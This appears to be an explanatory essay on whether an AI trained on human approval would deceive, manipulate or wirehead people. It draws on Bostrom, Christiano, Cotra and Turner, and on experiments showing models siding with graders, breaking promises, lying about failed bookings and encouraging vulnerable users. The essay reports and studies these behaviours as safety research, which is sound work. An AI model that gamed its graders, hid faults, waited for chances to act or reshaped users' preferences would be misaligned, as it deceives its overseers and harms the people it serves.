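# Would an AI trained to seek human approval keep humans alive but manipulated or wireheaded?

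## What the outcome is, and whether it would be a catastrophe

Chatbot developers train their systems using human approval, meaning people's favourable judgements of what a system did. Some writers on AI risk expect that training a system far more powerful than people in this way would lead to a disaster in which the AI kept people alive and made sure they went on approving, but did not serve them. It might manipulate them, which means changing what they believe or want by bypassing or misleading their judgement. Or it might wirehead them, which means producing pleasure or approval directly in the brain, without the circumstances that would normally cause it.

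### From a judgement to a number

In reinforcement learning, a training process gives a system a numerical reward for what it has just done and adjusts the system so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. A task like writing a useful report has no rules that determine the reward, as a board game does, so developers ask human raters to score samples of the system's behaviour. Nobody can score millions of samples by hand, so developers usually train a second model to predict the scores and use its predictions as the reward. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, outlined a version for a system that acts in the world, which the researcher Carl Shulman quotes in the comments on Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). In that version, raters see and score sequences of actions together with the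 observations that the system predicts would follow. Christiano is confident that a world that looks appealing on a screen is not the same as a good world, and he expects the gap to widen.

In a debate with fellow researcher Richard Ngo, Christiano described the process as a causal chain in which the system does the task, people think it did, it gets a high reward, and training selects the behaviour.

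Suppose the task is to inspect a chemical factory, repair what needs repair and report whether the plant is safe. A manager reads the report, believes it and enters a nine out of ten, and a computer stores the nine. On most days every link holds. Then a valve starts to leak in a place where no human inspector will look. A system that conceals the leak gets the same nine as a system that mends it, and may well do better than one that honestly reports a fault it could not fix. If training leaves the system with a goal of its own, that goal could attach to the chain at any of these points:

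- The factory. The system aims at a safe plant, and mends the valve whether or not anyone will ever know.
- The belief. It aims at the manager's being convinced that the plant is safe. Mending the valve achieves this, and so does a persuasive report or a gauge stuck at normal.
- The rating. It aims at the nine that the manager enters. A convinced manager will enter it, but so will a frightened or a drugged one.
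- The stored number. It aims at the record, and could write the nine there itself. Taking control of the process that produces one's own reward goes by the name of reward tampering.

People use "approval" to mean a person's belief that the AI did well, the act of rating it, or sometimes the recorded score, so a forecast about an approval-seeking AI needs to specify which one the AI seeks. An AI that seeks the belief might deceive people, and one that seeks the rating might wirehead them. An AI that seeks the recorded score has no obvious use for the person rating it.

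### Fixed smiles and electrodes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes this kind of outcome in *Superintelligence* (2014) as perverse instantiation, in which an AI satisfies the letter of its goal in a way that the people who set the goal would reject. Given the goal "make us smile", the AI could "paralyze human facial musculatures" (quoted in Petersen 2016, *Superintelligence as superethical*). An explanation of the argument on the website of the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, describes how the programmers might try to fix the goal. If they forbid direct interference with facial muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If they instead ask the AI to make us happy, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains.

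Bostrom goes on to argue that electrodes in living brains are an inefficient way to maximise pleasure. He thinks an AI would more plausibly copy human minds onto computers, give the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, record one minute of ecstasy and replay it on a loop at high speed. This requires only that the copies count as "us". Bostrom's series of examples therefore ends with digital copies, not living, wireheaded people, and citing him for the forecast that an AI would keep humans alive leaves out that last step.

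Bostrom argues that a superintelligent machine with the goal of making us happy would pursue that goal even though it would know we had meant something else. It would use its knowledge of what its programmers meant only to serve the goal, for instance by persuading them not to switch it off. A passage from his book, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only in roughly the way the sponsor intended, by giving helpful answers, showing a delightful personality and making money. It gets better at all this as it grows more capable, until it can work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would produce happiness more fully and reliably. If it cannot yet get away with that, it hides the idea and waits. Its good behaviour in the earlier years is therefore no guide to what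 it will do once it can use the electrodes.

It is unclear how much these cases show about training on ratings. Bostrom offers them as illustrations, and each begins with a goal that somebody has stated in a sentence. Training on ratings never states the goal, and what it instils instead is a separate question. Petersen doubts the set-up for a related reason. Nobody could write out in advance a goal as abstract as happiness, so an AI would have to learn it. For Petersen, learning a final goal is close to reasoning about final goals, which gives ethical reasoning a way to influence what the AI pursues. Reward is a difficult case for this view. Petersen reports Bostrom's reply that a reward signal cannot teach a complex goal, because the signal is in effect the goal and the AI can short-circuit it. Petersen suggests using many signals, which would be harder to game all at once. The IEET piece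 acknowledges a more basic difficulty, that nobody has settled how far-fetched a possibility must be before an argument about superintelligence should ignore it.

### Getting what one can measure

Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a problem that starts with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not, and that involves neither electrodes in the brain nor a single AI. To get Bob to vote for Alice, one can try many forms of persuasion and keep whatever works. Trial and error is not enough to help Bob find out whether Alice would help create the society he wants, because no quick measurement shows success. Christiano also contrasts improving someone's reported life satisfaction with helping them live a good life, lowering the number of reported crimes with preventing crime, and reducing a person's feeling of uncertainty with increasing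 their knowledge. Machine learning makes the measurable goal in each pair easier to achieve because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies.

Society then runs on measurable proxies that gradually diverge from the goals they represent. Corporations pursue profit and end up manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Investors think their money is changing the world, while their advisers manage that impression. Law enforcement creates a sense of security by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Legislation comes to consist of convincing stories about problems that people can no longer perceive properly. For a while, people notice and fix the flaws in the proxies. Later, the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning and have to be found by trial and error, which is itself aimed at another measurable target. Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone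 agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a time, and thoughtful people would disagree in good faith about whether the situation was bad. Eventually, humans lose any real ability to influence society's direction.

This manipulation has no single manipulator. The systems in Part I are corporations, agencies and millions of automated optimisers, each pursuing its own simple target, and none of them needs to aim at human approval in general. In terms of the factory, most of the targets are beliefs (a sense of security) or records (reported crimes), and Christiano describes an economy in which neither reflects the actual state of the plant any longer.

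People may not survive the failures the post describes. Part II concerns systems that seek influence for its own sake. They score well in training because that is a good way to gain influence, and they behave usefully for as long as doing so helps them. Some shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, then sets off a cascade of automation failures from which people cannot recover. Christiano also allows for a quieter ending in which military leaders give an order and nobody carries it out.

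Readers took Part I for a forecast of permanent, peaceful irrelevance, and Shulman objected in the comments that the wording invited this. Christiano thinks developers can probably build systems that avoid killing people, even with an objective as crude as taking actions that lead to videos people would rate as acceptable. The videos would still look fine after humanity had lost control. Shulman pointed out that such a system might tamper with the camera. Christiano replied that most routes to corrupted sensors pass through stages at which a weaker AI could catch hints of the corruption and give low reward, so this defence should hold until quite late. But Christiano also agreed that a robot takeover would follow soon after the decline in Part I, perhaps within about a year. Shulman regards a population of living but misled humans as unstable. If people still have fairly well-aligned AI,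 they will use it to undo the manipulation, and if they have lost the power to undo it, they will go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid all of this.

### Catastrophe without extinction

If the condition did last, it could be an existential catastrophe under both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, even though humans survived. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that could bring intelligent life that began on Earth to an early end, or cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His examples include the "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation remains intact but "locked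 into a terrible form, with little or no value". Bostrom's closest category is "flawed realization", in which humanity acquires something close to the most advanced technology possible, but the outcome is "dismally and irremediably flawed". He means that the future holds only a small part of the value it could have held, and that nobody can feasibly put it right.

Permanence is hard to define because almost nothing is strictly permanent. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of falling. If "potential" meant the best future still possible, the dictatorship would have destroyed none of it. Greaves concludes that potential has to mean something like expected value, the probability-weighted average value of possible futures. An event then counts as an existential catastrophe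 if it removes a large fraction of the expected value that humanity's immediate and painless extinction would remove.

A little arithmetic shows what this implies for the present question. Let the expected value of the future be 1 before the AI takes over and 0 after extinction. Let v be the value of the future if the degraded condition lasts, and q the chance of a recovery that restores everything. The expected loss is

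(1 − q) × (1 − v).

If v is 0.1 and q, the chance of recovery, is Greaves's 1%, the loss is about 0.89, close to the loss from extinction. With the same v and a 90% chance of recovery, the loss is 0.09. Disputes about whether a manipulated or wireheaded humanity would be a catastrophe are disputes about v or q, and which one matters more depends on the case.

People who are contented but deceived, as Christiano's investors are, have pleasant lives but many false beliefs about important things. Their satisfaction does not settle whether the outcome is a catastrophe, since the EA Forum's entry on dystopia, which follows Ord, includes a category for bad worlds that most of their inhabitants want, the "desired dystopia". On Bostrom's reckoning, their satisfaction might hardly matter. He assumes, for simplicity, that the value of lives adds up and does not depend on when they occur. A billion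 people living on Earth for a billion years would make 10¹⁶ lives, while a civilisation that spread through the accessible universe and ran minds on computers could hold at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. On these assumptions, if the AI keeps a human population on one planet and does nothing of value with everything else, v is practically zero however happy those people are.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about adding up lives. Greaves notes that it is less clear how bad even extinction would be on views that tie value to particular people's interests. Someone who holds such a view, and cares chiefly about the people living under the AI, has to ask whether those people's lives are going badly.

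### The experience machine

Philosophers have argued about this since 1974, when Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences they wished for. Most people say they would not plug in. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick's Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* reports his conclusion that something must matter to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. The argument is against hedonism about well-being, the theory that a life goes well exactly to the extent that it is pleasant. If Nozick is right, wireheaded people have lost nearly everything that made their lives worth having, and contented but deceived people have lost a good part of it. Hedonism implies instead that wireheaded people's lives are going very well, and that an AI that filled the universe with bliss would have come close to the best possible future. Bostrom, however, counts a world of vast numbers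 of very happy minds as a flawed realisation if some other crucial ingredient is missing.

Most people surveyed say they would not plug into the experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% refused in a survey by Dan Weijers and 71% in one by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. Hedonists reply that people refuse because they distrust strange technology and prefer whatever situation they are already in, which psychologists call status quo bias. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by asking participants to imagine learning that they had been living in a machine all along, and to choose whether to leave for a different life in reality. If contact with reality were what people valued, most should have chosen to leave. They did not reliably do so, and de Brigard concluded that the original intuition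 is poor evidence that people value reality as such.

Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, also thinks status quo bias best explains why people usually refuse the machine. But Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, argues that the replacement scenarios have biases of their own, and reports several experiments that look for a less biased one. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick’s experience machine*, compared how people respond to the machine and to pills, which are less invasive. De Brigard surveyed only students, and it is hard to know whether anyone filling in a form in a classroom can put themselves in the position of a person facing such a choice.

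The philosopher Eden Lin has a version of the argument that involves no choice, which Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out in a talk. It compares two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside, one lived in reality and the other in a machine. If the life in reality is higher in welfare, hedonism is false. Nobody moves from one life to the other, so there is no status quo for people to favor. Weijers and Nicholls ask how anyone knows that the real life is higher in welfare, and the answer seems to be that people just judge that it is.

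The experiments therefore weaken Nozick's argument without establishing hedonism. If people tend to prefer whatever life they are in, people inside a comfortable deception would tend to endorse it when asked, and their endorsement would be very weak evidence that it was good for them. An approval-trained AI could truthfully report that its subjects did not want to leave. Nozick also offers his subject a choice, whereas an AI that wireheads people to secure their ratings has not asked them. One can object to that lack of consent without holding any view about pleasure.

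### The way back, and a comfortable remnant

If people can undo the manipulation, whether it is a catastrophe depends mainly on q. Bostrom gives the example of a small population eking out a miserable existence amid great unused technology, which he says would be an existential catastrophe "if not reversed". A decade of mass deception from which humanity recovered would be terrible but would leave its long-term potential roughly unchanged. But manipulation acts on the faculties people would need in order to recover. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano worried that a society that goes down a bad path is "by construction now happy with where you are", with nobody outside it to suggest trying again. Greaves similarly considers a lock-in that has already happened without anyone having evidence of it, and wants a definition on which it counts as a catastrophe from the moment it occurs.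 So a manipulated population's health, technology and even formal right to change course would not by themselves show that q was high, because q depends on whether anyone could still see a reason to use them.

The hardest case to judge is the mildest, in which a small number of people live well under the AI but have no say over the future. They have not been deceived or wireheaded, and they may know what has happened. *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) has one premise that AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and a separate premise that this disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith does not assume that it is always good for humans to keep power.

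Whether this outcome would be a catastrophe depends largely on what happens to everything the surviving humans do not control. Bostrom and Ord both use "humanity" to mean more than one biological species. Ord, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, explains that the word is not meant to exclude our successors, and Greaves accepts that even a takeover by AI without feelings need not be a catastrophe if the AI goes on to create large numbers of beings whose lives go well. An AI that used the rest of the universe to protect a record of high ratings would create no such beings. The surviving humans' comfort would then hardly change the total, at least for anyone who adds up lives as Bostrom does. By the same reasoning, according to the EA Forum entry, a classical utilitarian might also count it as a dystopia if everyone enjoyed the life of today's most privileged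 citizens forever, because so much more was attainable.

At this point, classifying the outcome as simply a catastrophe or not starts to do more harm than good. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues at length against the assumption that likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless. If value comes in degrees, a world of free and well-informed people confined to one planet is better than a world of sedated ones, and the difference matters even if both fall under Bostrom's definition. Christiano similarly told Filan that there is no sharp line between a drastic loss and a moderate one, and that it is more useful to think about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost. He put that fraction close to but below 100% for a complete failure of alignment, since the result would probably not be as bad as a barren Earth.

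## Would training on approval produce an AI that wants approval?

An AI will deceive or drug people to keep their ratings high only if it cares about the ratings, and training does not guarantee that it will care. Reinforcement learning makes highly rated behaviour more common, but researchers disagree about how often it also makes the AI want high ratings or the rater's good opinion.

### Playing the training game

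In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do a research scientist's work from a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video and to imitate what people do at their desks. Magma then trains it with reinforcement learning on a huge variety of tasks, and much of the reward comes from people who inspect Alex's actions and their results.

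Cotra makes three assumptions. First, Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, without pausing before such models could defeat humanity. Second, training larger models on harder tasks with human feedback is enough to produce an AI that can advance frontier science by itself. Third, Magma corrects bad behaviour it can see in everyday situations but takes only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra finds the second assumption plausible. She adopts the other two, without claiming they are true, to work out what would happen if nobody took special care. If all three hold, she thinks an AI takeover is more likely than not.

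Cotra's argument starts from what Alex knows about its own situation. An AI that can automate science will understand how Magma trains it, because Magma wants it to do machine learning research, among other jobs, and because years of ratings contain a lot of information about what raters notice and believe. She compares Alex to a literature student who knows exactly how the professor's politics affect the marking.

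The raters also make systematic errors. They hold some false beliefs, they notice some aspects of performance more than others, and they give too little weight to rare disasters and to harms spread thinly over many people. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s and Alex had worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would have scored better by keeping quiet. Cotra would be very surprised if Magma's engineers had no similar blind spots.

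On some tasks, then, pleasing the raters scores higher than being honest with them. Suppose honesty lowers the score by one point on a ten-point scale, on one task in every hundred. An AI that is always honest averages 0.01 points less per task than one that is honest except where honesty lowers its score. That difference is tiny but consistent, and training moves the model towards whatever scores higher. If Magma somehow removed every such task, the honest AI would only match the other's score. Cotra calls the higher-scoring policy "playing the training game", which means looking as good as possible to evaluators while knowingly disregarding their intent whenever following it would make the AI look worse.

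Most of the obvious remedies would change how Alex games its training without stopping it from doing so. Cotra's *Appendices* to the essay discuss a ladder of judges, in which sixth-graders rate how honest Alex is with third-graders, ninth-graders rate how honest it is with sixth-graders, and so on, in the hope that Alex learns always to expect a better-informed judge. Cotra replies that Alex would know the ladder ends somewhere. It could act as though the best judges Magma can hire were always watching, and exploit the errors that even those judges make. Penalising Alex for taking staged opportunities to cheat gives it a reason to get better at telling them from real ones. If a failed grab for power is penalised, Alex has a reason to wait for a better moment.

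Some researchers hope that training will still produce an honest AI, because honesty is simpler than deception or because the AI will pick up the habit while it is too weak to deceive anyone. Children similarly learn not to steal when adults can easily catch them, and most still don't steal when they are older. Cotra doubts that Alex would learn this habit rather than others that help early in training, or that the habit would last if training kept rewarding Alex for dropping it. Her reply is reasonable but not decisive, because it assumes that training reliably finds the higher-scoring policy, however small its advantage. She invites sceptics to show repeatedly that they can predict when a model will fail to learn what training rewards.

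All this concerns behaviour, and an AI could play the training game without caring about approval for its own sake, as Cotra acknowledges. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and they ended up wanting companionship, money and prestige. Alex might similarly end up with a jumble of alien motives. It would still seek control, because it could satisfy those motives better if people could not use rewards to reshape it. Even an Alex that wanted to help people would have had to play the training game to keep its scores up, so its scores would not distinguish it from an Alex that wanted something else.

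This fallback strengthens Cotra's prediction of a takeover. It gives much less support to the prediction that people would survive as sources of approval, because an AI that sought ratings only as a means to something else could stop seeking them once nobody could retrain it.

### What reward reinforces

AI researcher Alexander Turner argued in 2022 that trained systems usually don't end up wanting reward. By his test, a system optimises for reward if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. At the chemical factory, such a system would rather leave the valve leaking and get a nine than mend it and not get the nine.

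Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that came just before it in a learning system, and these need not have been about reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Just before each press, the robot was recognising trash, grasping it and finding the bin, so the press strengthens those routines. Even if the robot later becomes clever enough to work out what the button does, Turner sees no reason why it would seize the button, because its decisions come from routines concerned with trash and no press has ever strengthened a plan to get hold of the button. It even has a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would gradually make the robot care about button presses instead of picking up trash.

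Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not eventually produce systems that want reward, using the same analogy to evolution that Cotra uses for her fallback. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that care chiefly about it. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always comes with reward. If the goal in a training maze is the only red object there, for example, the scores cannot show whether a system wants reward, wants to reach the goal or likes red things.

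Turner's reply defeats the claim that reward must become the goal. It is weaker against Cotra's argument, which depends on tasks where the intended behaviour does not earn the most reward. On those tasks, a system that aims only for the intended behaviour scores lower than one that aims for reward, so training can select between them.

The reply also depends on what a system is thinking about when the reward arrives. Turner asked why a robot early in training would not think "putting this away will lead to reward", and answered that one might as well ask why it would not think about the colour of the walls. In a note added in 2025, he wrote that he had not understood how pretraining on text would let a language model have thoughts about reward early in reinforcement learning. He now accepts that training on human feedback might well reinforce those thoughts, and regards the matter as empirical.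 Cotra had argued similarly in the *Appendices* that Alex would have read many papers about reinforcement learning before receiving its first rating, and might start maximising reward almost at once.

### Even odds

Richard Ngo, who debated Christiano about the causal chain, thinks Turner's and Cotra's claims are both too strong. Reward is an abstract goal, and a model may learn to want it only late in training. By then, simpler goals may already guide most of what the model does.

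Christiano argues that a model that cares about its evaluations will outscore one that cares only about the task, because it also earns points when the highest-rated behavior differs from doing the task well. He puts the odds that training produces a model that cares about its evaluations at about even. On his estimate, then, there is about a one-in-two chance that the AI won't want approval and so won't keep people alive to get it. Even if it does want approval, the outcome depends on what it would do to get it and whether it would need living people.

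Christiano's argument also leaves open what the model would care about. The manager's belief, the rating and the stored number nearly always agree in training, so, as with Turner's red object, we cannot tell from the scores which one the model is pursuing.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that wants a high grade and a model that wants to do what its developers intend will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research tell the two apart by changing what models believe about the grader and checking whether the models' behaviour changes to match.

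Researchers trained a model further on thousands of invented documents, such as company style guides and transcripts of staff meetings. In these documents, the automated grader that scores the model's code prefers one style, say single quotation marks, and the company's leadership prefers double ones. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then wrote code. Neither style is better, and the documents never describe how AI models behave, so a copy that follows the grader is not just imitating what it has read.

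Let *p* be the share of programs that use a style when the grader favours it and the other authority opposes it, and *q* the share when the preferences are the other way round. The measure is the difference in log-odds,

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)),

and a positive number means that the model sides with the grader. The second authority matters because, in early trials with only one, models tended to assume that everyone else agreed with it. As a check, the team trained three models to please a known authority. The measure mostly picked out the right one, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

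Højmark and colleagues then examined four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that built up its capabilities without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more strongly with the grader, whether it was pitted against OpenAI's leadership, the users or a fictional European law. When two of those rivals were pitted against each other, the results changed comparatively little between snapshots, which suggests that the run had made the grader in particular more important to the model. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

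A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool, and then could not finish its task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing at all costs and leaders who insist on honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

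| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2 in log-odds. In one transcript, the late model recalls that leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It reasons that the grader's tests would fail if it admitted defeat, then makes the promise and breaks it. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, produced a similar pattern.

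The right-hand column comes close to Turner's test. A late model that believes the grader rewards honesty usually leaves the task unfinished for the sake of the grade, although it also believes that leadership wants the task done. A general attachment to honesty cannot explain this, because the same model breaks its promise 87% of the time when it believes the grader rewards that. Both sets of documents draw attention to promise-keeping and made the early model break its promise less often, so the gap between the columns is better evidence than either column alone.

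Other evidence also suggests that models represent their graders and act on those representations. On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two o3 snapshots reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at it in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Thoughts about the grader evidently contributed to that model's reward, and Turner would expect training to strengthen them when they do.

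Cheating in training seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. One, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

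It is uncertain how far this generalises. The evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find it. Højmark and colleagues, who had to revise their documents many times before the method worked, warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the documents did not take hold. Still, vigji's result is a reason not to assume that every such training run has the effect seen in o3.

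### Why variety might matter

One possible reason models differ is that some are trained on a wider variety of tasks than others. Even in 2022, Turner allowed that a broad curriculum might favour thoughts about reward. A routine for solving mazes doesn't earn reward for writing sonnets, but working out what the grader wants can earn reward on both tasks.

*Physics of RL* turns this idea into a toy mathematical model. In the model, reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training is diverse enough. Plotted against the starting probability of such reasoning on logarithmic scales, the diversity needed is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the diversity needed by a roughly constant factor.

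Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Most of the discussion so far has been qualitative, and such measurements could test arguments like the one about variety.

If variety in training does favour reward-seeking, using raters with many different biases could backfire. Some researchers had hoped that the biases would cancel out, leaving honesty as the only strategy that pleased every rater. Cotra objected in the *Appendices* that variety also makes fixed habits less useful and favours an AI that works out how to get the most reward from each episode. The company in her scenario trains Alex on as wide a range of tasks as it can.

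### From a grader to a person

Højmark and colleagues measure whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, which it could do for several reasons. It might want reward for its own sake, or want it to protect some other goal from further training. Alex Mallen, who writes for Redwood Research, uses "fitness-seekers" for a wider group of AIs that aim at something close to whatever lets them survive training. One kind wants high reward over a whole episode, another wants each action to be reinforced, and another wants developers to deploy it, regardless of its reward. None of these goals is human approval, but each could give an AI a reason to seek it.

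The grader in the o3 experiments is an automated process that scores code, and it can give a high score without any person believing that the code is good. The experiments also set this grader against a kind of human approval. The invented documents describe users as a worldwide community of programmers who prefer a certain style and more often accept code written in it. As the run went on, o3 increasingly followed the grader when it conflicted with the users' preferences. This is evidence that training can produce an AI that wants the grade, and it counts slightly against the idea that such an AI would care about satisfying people for its own sake.

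Training on human ratings might turn out differently, because the reward then depends on somebody's opinion. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained on human feedback may be most alert to reward in conversation, but most of their tests involved coding. Even a chat model usually gets most of its reward from a second model that predicts the human rating, not from a person. To learn whether a chat model pursues the predicted score or the person's approval, researchers would have to make the two conflict, for instance by giving it documents in which the predicted score goes up when the human rater is disappointed.

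## Would such an AI manipulate people or change what they want?

Suppose training has left the AI at the chemical factory wanting the manager's good opinion. It can earn that opinion by mending the valve, or keep it by hiding the leak. It can also change how the manager judges it. A manager who has come to think small leaks are normal, or who has grown fond of the AI and hates to mark it down, will give a leaking plant a nine even if nobody has lied about the valve.

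### Making people easier to please

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system that gains by satisfying people's future preferences can gain more by changing those preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe the same incentive in a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. In their simulation, showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. The team trained some recommenders in the ordinary way and others with an extra outer loop that regularly replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate. The second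 group became accurate faster, and its users' interests drifted further. The goal was accuracy in both groups, so a new training method can bring out an incentive to change people that previously went unused. The simulation doesn't measure how suggestible real readers are, because the team built the influence into it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, whose co-authors include Russell, give the problem a formal model. At each step *t*, a person is in a cognitive state θₜ, which covers anything that affects their judgement of the AI, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action may change the world, the person's state or both. Each state has its own reward function, so the same event can score differently depending on who the person has become. Before anyone can say which behaviour is best, somebody has to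 decide whose scoring counts. Two obvious choices are

approval at the time: the sum over *t* of R(θₜ), and

original preferences: the sum over *t* of R(θ₀),

where R(θ) is the score that a person in state θ gives to what happens at that step.

Suppose a user gives an assistant 5 points for each step of ordinary service, or 50 over ten steps. The assistant could instead spend the first step nudging the user towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. It would get no points for that step but 10 for each of the other nine, for a total of 90. With their original preferences, the user would have given those nine steps 1 point each.

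| | Approval at the time | Original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service for ten steps | 50 | 50 |
| One step of nudging, then nine steps | 90 | 9 |

An assistant that maximises approval at the time will nudge. More generally, if a user gives *a* points a step before the nudge and *b* points after it, nudging wins over *H* steps whenever *b*(*H* − 1) is greater than *aH*, or

*H* > *b* / (*b* − *a*).

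With these numbers, the nudge produces more total approval than not nudging if the relationship lasts more than two steps. If the nudge raised approval only from 5 to 5.1, the relationship would have to last more than 51 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for a person with two possible states who cannot return to the first. If the changed person's average approval can be higher than the best the unchanged person would ever give, changing the person always produces more total approval over a long enough horizon.

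Scoring by original preferences blocks this nudge, but it would also block changes that people welcome. Suppose the "nudge" is a music appreciation course that raises a user's rating of string quartets from 1 point to 10, and the user is glad of the change. The numbers in the table stay the same, so any formula that uses only those numbers must give the course and manipulation the same score. Carroll and colleagues similarly observe that changing the story in an example can make the same influence seem welcome.

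Maximising people's original preferences can also trap them. One of the paper's examples is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe them. Maximising his approval at the time makes him a believer whenever there are more than two steps. Maximising his original preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts out a believer, it keeps him one and draws him back if he stops believing. This rule can also change people. Derek, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximised his original preferences would push him into that life and keep him there.

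Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either rewards some objectionable influence or is too cautious to be very useful. The usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles one of the more permissive objectives, in which the person judges everything at the end. That gives the AI a reason to win the person over by any available means. The most cautious objective lets the AI act only if every version of the person it could bring about would prefer the result to what would happen if the AI did nothing. In many cases, including Bob's, the AI then does nothing.

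In this model, persuading people, flattering them and putting electrodes in their brains are all just actions that change θ. They differ in how much effort and resources they take, and in how high and how reliable the later ratings are. If an AI maximises the ratings it will receive over a long period, whether it manipulates people or wireheads them depends on which takes less effort and resources and which it can do without being stopped.

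### What models learn from users' thumbs

The first clear demonstrations came from small models and simulated people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, a user asks for a flight and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. The chatbot learned to report a successful booking or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. This comes closest to the ten-step example because the chatbot influences a choice first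 and collects the ratings afterwards, though Williams and colleagues concede that the set-up is unrealistic.

In their conversations resembling therapy, some simulated users were vulnerable and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging drug use, theft or violence, while the others rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and give them that encouragement, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The users' background notes hinted at who was gullible, but the result held without that hint.

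The remedies were disappointing. Adding standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training material, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests often showed no change in toxicity or sycophancy (pleasing users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) after the harmful training.

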